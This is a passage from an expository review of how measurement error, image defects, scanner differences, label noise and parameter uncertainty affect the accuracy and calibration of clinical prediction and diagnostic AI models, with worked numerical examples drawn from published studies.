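Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, extended the simulations to models that predict when an event will happen. With a million simulated people at each stage, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58, and the ratio of observed to predicted events ranged from 0.89 to 1.19 instead of being 1. As before, random error caused most of the loss in ranking performance, while systematic shifts affected calibration but barely changed ranking.

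### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, passes light of two wavelengths through the tissue. It uses the amount of light the blood absorbs to estimate what percentage of the haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. A more accurate measurement requires blood from an artery.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues compared the two methods in 903 patients in English intensive care units. They tested five types of oximeter that the NHS had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity or a colour chart. At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the device.

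This small difference matters a lot near a cut-off. NHS guidance told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. Patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms. All five devices also read too low at high oxygen levels, so the higher readings on dark skin could be closer to the true level in that range.

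In contrast, *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* found no clinically significant association between skin pigmentation and error in 4,030 pairs of measurements from 579 hospital patients. It used hospital records, whereas Martin and colleagues tested cheap home devices and caution that their results may not apply to hospital equipment.

Oximeter error depends on skin tone, so it is differential in the statistical sense only if the disease is also more common among people with a particular skin tone. It still causes a problem for a model that has no information about skin tone, because a reading of 94% corresponds to different true oxygen levels in patients with different skin tones and the model can only learn an average. The model may be well calibrated overall but understate the danger for patients with dark skin.

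Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, used 163,396 nearly simultaneous pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements to test how oximeter errors affect AI models. They trained two models to predict death, identical except that one used the oximeter readings and the other the arterial values. Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3% too high, the oximeter model identified 59% of those who died and the arterial model identified 63%.

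That is four more missed deaths in every hundred, although the models predicted death, not a diagnosis. The comparison also selected patients because their oximeters had read too high. It therefore shows how a large error affects predictions, and the average effect for patients with dark skin could be smaller.

Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not remove the problem, because the model can partly infer ethnicity from other inputs. *Bias in vital signs* reports that models could predict a patient's ethnicity from oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate with an AUROC of 0.72. The AUROC was 0.60 when arterial oxygen values replaced the oximeter readings.

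Correcting pulse oximeter readings by race is not a good solution. According to *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), oximeters read 2.6 percentage points too high on average for Black patients, compared with 1.7 for all patients. But the differences between groups grew as the readings fell, so subtracting a fixed amount for each group would be wrong at most oxygen levels. Skin colour also varies widely within each racial group, so any race-based correction would be wrong for many individuals.

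Better devices would deal with the cause. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, calculate that oximeters could miss fewer low oxygen levels if their light sources each emitted a single wavelength. They worked from published error figures and did not test a new device on patients.

Regulators may also require better testing. The current international standard requires measurements from only 10 people and sets no conditions on skin tone. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed testing on at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues note, however, that the draft would still allow a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, as large as the biggest difference they found.

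### Keeping measurements comparable

The most direct remedy is to measure each predictor in the clinic the same way the model's developers did. For blood tests, this depends partly on harmonisation, which means making different manufacturers' assays give the same result for the same sample. Gounden and Moodley report progress since the early 2000s but still describe the lack of harmonisation as a considerable obstacle.

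The pregnancy example suggests that a model can work with different blood-testing kits when their results have been successfully harmonised. The two kits agreed almost perfectly, and swapping them hardly affected the predictions. However, with only 75 patients, the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect from swapping kits.

A clinic can't measure predictors the way a model's developers did unless it knows their methods. Whittle, Peat and colleagues, in *Measurement error and timing of predictor values for multivariable risk prediction models*, reviewed 33 studies from 2015 that developed prediction models. They judged 51 of the 151 predictors to be at high risk of measurement error, which the developers had not accounted for. Only eight studies stated both when doctors should use the model and when its developers had measured the predictors.

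Statistical methods can estimate what a predictor's slope would be without measurement error. In the blood marker example, this would restore the slope from 0.8 to 1. Luijken and colleagues warn in a 2020 study that such corrections may widen the gap between development and practice. A model with the corrected slope would give predictions that are too extreme in a clinic whose readings are still noisy.

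Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, but the developers and the clinic need to average the same number of readings. Research studies often average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy doctor may take one. If the developers used two readings of the blood marker and the clinic uses one, the calibration slope is 0.9.

### Recalibrating a model

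If the measurement has already changed, a hospital can recalibrate the model by comparing the predictions with its own patients' diagnoses, then adjusting the intercept, the slope or both. Subtracting 0.5 from every patient's log odds fully corrects for the analyser that reads half a unit too high. For the clinic with noisy readings, multiplying the slope by 0.8 and adjusting the intercept restores the correct probabilities, but the AUROC stays at 0.74 because recalibration can't recover the lost information.

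Luijken and colleagues (2022) give a real example in which adjusting a model's baseline risk worked well. The model, which predicts type 2 diabetes over six years, forecast more than twice as many cases as occurred among 15,464 people who had medical examinations in Japan. After the adjustment, the ratio of observed to predicted cases rose from 0.47 to 1.02. The model probably overpredicted because diabetes was much rarer in this group than in the one used to build it, so the example is only indirect evidence about changes in measurement.

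Recalibrating on all patients together also can't correct an error that differs between groups. If an oximeter reads correctly on light skin and too high on dark skin, a single adjustment can correct the average error but leave readings too low on light skin and still too high on dark skin.

### Testing models with altered inputs

The same 2022 paper sets out a method for finding these problems before a hospital uses the model. Developers pick a predictor that clinics are likely to measure differently, search the literature for the probable size of the shift and the random error, add both to the test data and report how the model's performance changes. The paper's example is the diabetes model, which was tested with measured height and weight although clinics might rely on the figures patients give.

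Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, ran a similar experiment on seven common types of model, trained to diagnose covid-19 from routine blood tests. They used records from 1,422 patients at a Milan emergency department and randomly altered the test patients' results, using published and measured figures for biological and analytical variation. The best AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.69. When they trained models on 100 altered copies of each patient's results, the best AUROC on altered test data was 0.86.

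The fall would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the original results already contained biological and analytical variation before the researchers added more. Its size is also surprising, because the alterations barely changed the overall distribution of results for the four most informative tests. The researchers added different amounts of variation to the results of infected and uninfected patients, so the models trained on altered copies may have learned to use that difference to tell the two groups apart.

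Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, report that Yesil and colleagues added 26 realistic combinations of systematic assay error to the inputs of a model that predicts sepsis. Performance varied, but none of the AUROC differences they tested was statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because systematic shifts mostly harm calibration, which AUROC does not measure. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend repeating such stress tests with realistic bias, imprecision and missing values, and accounting for new reagent batches and analysers.

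Laboratories can also try to catch a shift before it affects many patients by monitoring routine results for signs that an assay has drifted, such as a rise in the average sodium level. This is called patient-based quality control. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report a comparison by Su and colleagues in which a neural network reduced the number of patient results affected before detection by an average of 62% across six tumour markers, relative to the traditional method. However, a change in the patient population can look like assay drift, as when a hospital opens a cancer ward and its average tumour marker results rise.

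## Poor images and disputed reference diagnoses

A scan or photograph gives a diagnostic model thousands or millions of measurements, and a single fault in the equipment can alter them all. The reference diagnosis is also often an expert's opinion of the same image, and experts disagree, a problem that seldom arises with blood tests.

### How defects alter an image

An image classifier relies on differences in brightness and colour between neighbouring pixels. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens these differences and makes the smallest spots disappear first. The earliest signs of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, are tiny red dots, so a slightly blurred photograph of a diseased eye can look like one of a healthy eye.

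Noise is random variation in brightness. X-ray images become noisier as the dose falls, because fewer photons reach the detector. Cutting the dose to a quarter roughly doubles the noise relative to the signal. Artefacts are marks that the patient's anatomy did not produce, such as a smear on the lens or the streaks around a metal implant. They can hide disease or resemble it. Poor positioning can leave a tumour outside the frame, and the model still receives a full set of pixels with no sign that anything is missing.

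A different scanner may change the contrast, colour or sharpness of every image in the same way. The images can look good to a radiologist but differ from those in the model's training data.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Developers can set a model to reject images that are too poor to read, but this has drawbacks. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses were trying out Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Before it arrived, nurses emailed photographs to an ophthalmologist and typically waited one to two weeks for results on those that looked normal. The new system could give a result during the visit, but its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold.

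Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article from April 2020. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and they resented sending away patients in whom they saw no sign of disease.

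*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. The model was accurate on images it could use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, found that its accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%.

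Rejection rates were high in India as well as Thailand. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Google's system rejected 947 of 4,537 photographs (20.9%) as unusable for grading retinopathy, while human graders rejected 596 (13.1%), so the graders could read at least 351 of the images that the system rejected. Photographs that patients take themselves may be even worse. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases of skin complaints, and all three dermatologists considered the pictures good enough in only 318.

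Rejected images are also a biased sample, because some diseases make an eye hard to photograph. In *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, 21.4% of patients at a specialist eye service had no usable measurement of the optic disc. Of these patients, 10.0% had a detached retina, compared with 1.2% of the rest, which implies that about 70% of the patients with a detachment had no usable measurement. A test that leaves such patients out will miss many of the most urgent cases, and a clinic that treats an unreadable image as showing no disease will send them home.

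### Accuracy on imperfect images

Mild image defects may have little effect on a specialised model's performance. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* graded retinal photographs by how clearly they showed two landmarks, the optic disc and the macula. Mild or moderate loss of clarity did not affect the model's performance. In the group with the least clear optic discs, sensitivity (the proportion of diseased patients the model detects) fell to 81%, while specificity (the proportion of healthy patients it correctly clears) hardly changed. This is what one would expect if blur hides small signs of disease without creating false ones.

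General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text have done worse. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* tested several on retinal photographs that were partly obscured but still readable. The accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, fell by 41% and its specificity by 77.5%, so it called many healthy eyes diseased. The test used only 100 such photographs, and even on clean images the best model, GPT-4o, was right 73% of the time. The results are evidence that artefacts can cause false alarms, but weaker evidence of how often current models raise them, because developers have since released much stronger ones.

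### Scanners and their settings

A change in scanner settings can matter more than visible damage to an image. A CT scanner's software turns raw X-ray measurements into a picture using a filter called a reconstruction kernel. A sharp kernel brings out fine detail but amplifies noise (*Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*).

In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial program on chest scans from 300 people, each reconstructed in several ways. The program checked each scan for a solid or partly solid nodule of at least 30 cubic millimetres, the kind that determines the next step in lung cancer screening. Among scans in which radiologists had found such a nodule, it flagged 77.5% when they were reconstructed with a medium-soft kernel and 31.5% when they were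 reconstructed with a sharp one.

With the sharp kernel, the program still marked 82% of the important nodules, compared with 87% with the medium-soft one, but it often misclassified them. Among nodules that both the program and the radiologists identified as the largest, they agreed on the type in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the sharp one. In a 69-year-old woman, for example, the sharp kernel led the program to classify a solid nodule as calcified, which would exclude it from further assessment. Changing the slice thickness from one to two millimetres made no substantial difference.

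Hardware can have a similar effect on scores. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one program to 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three types of machine. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose a single threshold of 23 for all three types, then the best threshold for each type.

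| Machine | Median score, all women | Median score, cancers found at screening | Sensitivity, common threshold | Sensitivity, machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 65.7% | 77.1% |

The manufacturer had trained the program mainly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A typical cancer on the Philips machine scored 28, just above the common threshold. Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged across all machines from 18.6% to 12.7%, but sensitivity on the Philips machine remained poor. Only 35 women examined on that machine had cancer, so the sensitivity estimate of 65.7% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 48% to 81%). The difference in scores is much more certain. Philips scores averaged about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics.

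In Britain, a Google system flagged too many women for recall. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 mammograms from the National Health Service. It would have recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer Hologic machine. The researchers then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two screening services involved, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers had to reset the threshold, which they had chosen using images from 2016.

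The system's AUROC was 0.98 in both the old data and live use, so it still ranked patients as well as before. Kelly and colleagues attribute the extra recalls to changes between 2016 and 2023 but don't establish how much of the increase came from new machines. Human readers' results had also changed.

The effect of a new scanner depends on the type of image. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), models lost accuracy on images from an unfamiliar scanner in 11 of 14 comparisons. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. However, Mao and colleagues' results show that changes in CT settings can still impair model performance, even when the scanner stays the same.

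*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested models that find dividing cells in scanned microscope slides of breast cancers. The models were graded by F1 score, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. Their average score was 0.683 on images from the scanner used in training and 0.325 on images from a different scanner.

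Newer models start from foundation models, large networks that convert a slide into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared 14 of them on 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five devices. Because the slides were the same, differences between patients can't explain differences between scanners. The AUROC stayed largely stable across scanners but calibration shifted, and larger models were not reliably more robust.

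Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* that foundation models can also learn how a particular laboratory stains its slides. If one hospital treats unusually aggressive cancers, a model may learn to treat that hospital's stain as a sign of aggressive cancer. One remedy, from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), is to train the network on images of the same piece of tissue made with different stains and scanners, so that it learns to produce similar numbers for all the images.

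Hospitals can use the same idea for testing. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends putting some slides through both the old and the new equipment and comparing the model's outputs. It treats a new scanner model as a major change requiring full revalidation. Smaller changes are easy to overlook. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found differences in settings that are likely to affect how images look, and several versions of Hologic's software in use at the same time.

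### How often experts disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement between experts with kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* reviews how consistently pathologists recognise cancer that has spread along nerves. Four experienced specialists looking at prostate biopsies had an average kappa of 0.73 and disagreed on 24.5% of cases. Kappas ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 when experienced pathologists assessed a related feature, the spread of bowel cancer into veins outside the bowel wall.

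High agreement on a simple question can hide disagreement on a more specific one. The two radiologists in Mao and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a scan contained an important nodule (kappa 0.84). One found 114 such scans and the other 101, but they chose the same nodule in only 85.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish two causes of disagreement between readers. Readers may make mistakes because they are tired, inexperienced or struggling with the labelling software, and hiring more or better readers reduces this kind of disagreement. The image may also lack the information needed to make the diagnosis. If a photograph fits both a harmless growth and a melanoma, more opinions will not settle which it is, though a biopsy might.

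### Labels taken from written reports

Having experts label hundreds of thousands of images is expensive, so developers often use a program to extract the labels from the radiologists' original reports. The labels then contain both the radiologists' errors and the program's. If radiologists report 90% of pneumonias and the program recognises 95% of those reports, only 85.5% of the patients with pneumonia get the right label.

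Reports are hard to convert into labels partly because doctors hedge. A program has to classify "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as yes, no or neither. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), four language models made 8,610 comparisons between pairs of hedging phrases, to rank the phrases by the certainty they express. Any two models agreed about 86% of the time. That is good agreement for such a task, but it measures consistency between the models and doesn't show what the radiologists meant.

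Other errors remain even if the program reads every sentence correctly. A radiologist may not mention a long-standing abnormality the referring doctor already knows about, so the program records it as absent. A report may also draw on the patient's history or an earlier scan, and the label then describes something the current image doesn't show.

### Label errors in training

Random label errors distort a model's probabilities more than its rankings. Suppose that readers correctly label 90% of patients with a disease, wrongly label 5% of those without it as diseased, and make these mistakes regardless of what else the image shows. If a patient's true probability of disease is *p*, the probability of a positive label is

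0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*.

With enough data, a model trained on these labels learns this figure instead of *p*. It gives 13.5% to a patient whose true probability is 10%, and 73% to one whose true probability is 80%. The ranking of patients by probability does not change, and a developer who knows the readers' error rates can reverse the formula to recover *p*. Wrong labels do more damage in a small dataset, because a flexible network can memorise them.

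Systematic errors depend on something in the image or the patient, and more data does not remove them. Suppose that readers recognise a skin cancer in 90% of affected patients with light skin but only 60% of those with dark skin, with 5% false positives in both groups. If two patients each have a 50% probability of cancer, the model learns to predict 47.5% for the one with light skin and 32.5% for the one with dark skin, and so ranks them differently despite their equal risk. If the same readers label the test images, the model will appear well calibrated in both groups. Treating untested patients as healthy, as some developers do with health records, causes the same kind of error.

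### Combining several opinions

The simplest way to reduce mistakes is a majority vote. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But suppose all readers misread the same 10% of images, and each correctly reads about 94.4% of the rest. Each reader is still right 85% of the time, but the majority is right only 89% of the time, and adding readers cannot raise this above 90%.

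A majority vote also discards any record of disagreement. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters judged from 1,018 photographs whether a patient's bowel was clean enough for an examination. They agreed completely on 47.2% of the images and settled another 52.7% by a two-to-one vote, but both groups of labels look equally certain in the finished dataset.

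In adjudication, readers discuss the cases they disagree on, or a senior colleague decides. In Mao and colleagues' study, two radiologists reviewed their disagreements together and agreed that 111 scans showed an important nodule. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can't supply information that the image lacks, and the more senior reader may simply prevail.

Statistical models can give more weight to more accurate readers. The best-known method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, doesn't require known correct diagnoses. It takes the majority vote as a first guess and estimates each reader's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of disease in each case, re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

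Suppose a strict reader detects 70% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones, while a lenient reader detects 95% and wrongly flags 25%. The prior probability of disease is 20%. If only the strict reader reports disease, the two likelihood ratios (35 and 0.067) raise the probability to 37%. If only the lenient reader does, the probability is 23%. A vote would be tied in both cases. *STABLEVAL* (2026) applies this kind of model to the evaluation of AI systems, and its estimates show which raters are strict and which are lenient.

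The basic method assumes that readers make mistakes independently. If two readers trained at the same hospital misread the same images in the same way, the method will overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

### Label errors in testing

A good model can look poor when the reference diagnosis is wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it labels 220 patients as diseased, but only 180 of them are.

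If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, the model flags 162 of the 180 and 4 of the 40, so its measured sensitivity is 166/220, or 75%. Measured specificity falls only slightly, to 88%, because most of the patients the reference labels healthy are healthy. Measured sensitivity falls further when the disease is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were ill, it would be 31% for the same model, because most of the patients labelled as diseased would be healthy.

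Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the model misses the same 20 diseased patients as the reference, and its 80 false alarms include all 40 of the reference's. The model then flags all 220 patients the reference labels as diseased.

| Model | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent mistakes | 75% | 88% |
| 90% accurate, shared mistakes | 100% | 95% |
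| Perfect | 82% | 97% |

The model that repeats the reference's mistakes appears to detect more disease than a perfect model would. Researchers who know the reference's error rates can correct for them, but the usual correction assumes that the model's errors are independent of the reference's. Applied to the second row, it would give an impossible sensitivity of 122%. If the model shared fewer of the reference's mistakes, the corrected figure would still be too high but might look believable.

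Shared mistakes are likely when the same experts label the training and test images, or when an image misleads both people and programs. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examines the second case. Shared tools can also cause such mistakes. In Mao and colleagues' study, one of the two radiologists measured nodules with the software package being tested.

Reference diagnoses can also be biased if the readers have seen the model's answer. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI assistance raised agreement between radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74. But when at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. The greater agreement may therefore partly reflect readers following the same advice. If researchers used these assisted readings as the reference, they would be scoring the AI against opinions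 it had influenced.

A reference based on later events can avoid some of this. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found at the original screening, Google's system had a sensitivity of 91%. When they added cancers found during the next 39 months, the system's sensitivity was 54% and the first human reader's was 44%. Counting only the cancers found at screening leaves out those the human readers missed, but the 39-month count probably includes some that were not yet visible, or did not yet exist, at the time of the mammogram.

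Faulty labels can also change which model appears best. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites work by Maier-Hein and colleagues showing that rankings in image analysis competitions depended on who had labelled the images and how the organisers combined the labellers' opinions. Checking the test data helps. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had several dermatologists review suspect images in six widely used test sets, removed irrelevant images and near-duplicates, and estimated how many labels were wrong.

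### Keeping disagreement in the test

Stutz and colleagues tested models without first reducing the experts' opinions to a single answer. The models had to sort photographs of skin conditions, taken with ordinary cameras, into 419 possible diagnoses. For each case in their main example, six dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered likely.

The earlier method gave a condition one point each time a dermatologist ranked it first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It treated the condition with the most points as the correct diagnosis. In one difficult case, the leading candidates were haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. If conditions that a dermatologist ranked equally each receive full points, haemangioma wins by 3.5 to 3.3. A standard test would treat haemangioma as the truth and ignore the narrow margin.

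Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, each compatible with what the dermatologists had written. They scored each classifier against the most likely condition in every set and averaged the results. They repeated this for different levels of trust in the dermatologists, since nobody knew how reliable the dermatologists were.

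In the difficult case, two classifiers each offered three diagnoses. Both included haemangioma, so both would pass the standard test, but only one included melanoma. Under the new method, that classifier scored 100% and the other 70%. With a second statistical model, the scores were 99% and 52%, so the result also depends on how researchers represent disagreement.

In at least a quarter of all cases, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain. A classifier's accuracy, measured by how often its top three diagnoses included the leading one, varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which of the 1,000 sets the researchers used. The older method typically gave a higher accuracy than the new average. A 4-point difference is modest, but it could easily change which of two similar classifiers a developer chooses.

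Accuracy fell much further when the classifiers had to match the dermatologists' two or three leading diagnoses instead of only the first, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. Requiring an exact match makes this a demanding test, but a doctor who uses a list of possible diagnoses needs the second and third entries to be sensible too.

In a small, informal review of some of the most disputed cases, two dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, and only a little to mistakes by their colleagues. If they are right, more readers would not have produced a much clearer answer. The method also can't detect an error that all six dermatologists shared, because it compares classifiers with their opinions rather than with biopsies.

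When experts are evenly divided, a high score may be impossible. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may then do no better than random labelling. If half of all dermatologists would call a spot benign and half would call it malignant, an expert's answer will match a randomly chosen colleague's only half the time, the same as a coin toss.

Disagreement also affects what a model's percentages mean. Suppose six of nine dermatologists diagnose melanoma in every picture of a certain kind. The majority label is always melanoma, so a model calibrated against those labels should give a probability close to 100%, even though a third of the experts disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measured this effect on about 25,000 images of skin lesions. After a standard recalibration against majority labels, one network's probabilities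 were off by an average of 18.7 percentage points. A modified method that used the same labels reduced this to 9.3 points, but for a second network the error fell only from 17.0 to 15.5. The researchers simulated the nine opinions for each image from typical rates of confusion between diagnoses, so the results do not reflect how much harder some images are to diagnose than others.

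## Uncertainty in one patient's probability and declining to diagnose

Even when every finding about a patient is correct, a model can give the wrong probability because the numbers inside it are wrong. The builders of a Bayesian network estimate many of the probabilities in its tables from small groups of patients, or ask an expert to guess. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how much such error a network can tolerate.

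### Noise in a network's own probabilities

The usual experiment takes a finished network, treats its probabilities as correct and disturbs them at random. Adding noise directly could push a probability below 0 or above 1. Researchers therefore convert each probability *p* to log odds, add a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, and convert the result back:

Lo(*p*) = log₁₀[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

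new *p* = Lo⁻¹[Lo(*p*) + Normal(0, σ)]

The logarithm is base 10, so a shift of 0.2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6, and a shift of 1 does so by 10. In the Bayes example, 80% of people with the disease have the symptom. A shift of 0.2 would raise that figure to 86% or lower it to 72%.

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, added noise to the probabilities in real networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. Even large amounts of noise reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. Performance also suffered little when they converted rough frequency ratings into very different sets of probabilities, or tested the networks on patients whose diseases the networks did not cover. They concluded that belief networks don't need highly precise probabilities.

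They measured performance by the average probability that the networks gave to the diseases patients actually had, and errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose two hospitals each build a slightly wrong version of the network in the Bayes example. Shifts of 0.2 make the symptom look more informative at one hospital and less informative at the other, so a patient with the symptom gets a probability of 41% at the first and 22% at the second. The average is 32%, close to the correct 31%, although both hospitals are wrong by about 10 percentage points.

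Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues recognised part of this problem in a companion paper, *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision in Probabilities?* (1996). They acknowledged that their measure was insensitive to symmetric noise, but found that asymmetric noise also had only modest effects. They also noted that the correct probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, where noise changes them little. A shift of 0.2 in the final log odds lowers a probability of 99% to 98.4%, but one of 50% to 39%. The networks were therefore most robust for patients whose diagnosis was already clear.

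Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables that covers 11 liver diseases. Its probabilities came from the records of 699 patients at a Warsaw clinic. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because each disease is rare and this type of noise tends to raise small probabilities. For example, a shift of 1 turns 1% into either 9% or 0.1%, which average almost 5%. But in individual patients, the noise changed which disease was most probable.

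Oniśko and Druzdzel then counted how often the network's leading diagnosis was correct. For each patient, they estimated the network's probabilities from the other patients' data, added noise and tested the network on that patient. They did the same with seven smaller networks built from public medical datasets. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, but noise below about 0.2 had little effect on any network.

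Errors that made the probabilities too extreme did the least damage, and errors that made them too cautious did the most. Experts tend to err towards the extremes, but this result is only partly reassuring because the measure covers only whether the right disease comes first. A network that gives 99% where it should give 70% can keep every disease in the correct order and still badly mislead a doctor who acts on the percentage.

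In Hepar II, noise in the laboratory tests reduced accuracy most, and noise in the disease nodes (the variables that represent the diseases) also mattered. Noise in the patient's history and physical examination did less harm, though the differences were fairly small. In most of the four other networks that allowed the comparison, probabilities close to the disease in the diagram mattered more than distant ones. A builder with limited time should therefore check those closer probabilities first.

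### Wrong numbers and wrong findings

These experiments changed the networks' probability tables but did not change the patients' findings. Noise in Hepar II's laboratory nodes makes the network's probabilities inaccurate, such as the probability that a patient with cirrhosis has high bilirubin. It does not represent errors in patients' bilirubin results.

A false finding can do far more harm to the patient concerned than noise in the model's probabilities. If a patient in the Bayes example denies a symptom he has, the model divides his odds by 4 when it should multiply them by 4, an error of a factor of 16. On the scale used for the noise, that is a shift of 1.2, six times the level the networks tolerated well. An error in a table affects every patient who has the finding, so a hospital can discover it by comparing predictions with later diagnoses, but one patient's false answer leaves no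 such pattern. A network that works with rough probabilities may therefore still be unreliable when the data about a patient are bad.

### One patient, 59,400 models

Developers also make many choices besides the numbers in a table. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) examined how much these choices affect the estimated probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. They set aside 100 of the 1,122 patients, all of whom had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, for testing. Each model used the same six predictors, including age, tumour size and CA125, a blood marker that was missing for 31% of patients.

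The researchers built the model in 33 ways, from logistic regression to random forests. They also used six ways of defining the tumour measurements or handling missing values, and took the training patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples of patients, so each test patient received 59,400 probabilities, one from each model. The 95% range in the table is the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of them.

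| What varied | Training patients | Average AUROC | Average 95% range for one patient | Models that disagreed with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of patients | 400 | 0.92 | 22 points | 6% |
| Only the sample of patients | 10,000 | 0.93 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 400 | 0.92 | 46 points | 12% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 10,000 | 0.93 | 39 points | 11% |

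When only the sample varied, larger training sets removed most of the disagreement about whether a woman's risk reached the usual 10% decision threshold. When everything varied, training on 25 times as many patients narrowed the average range of risk estimates only from 46 to 39 percentage points. For one woman, the estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%, even with 10,000 training patients.

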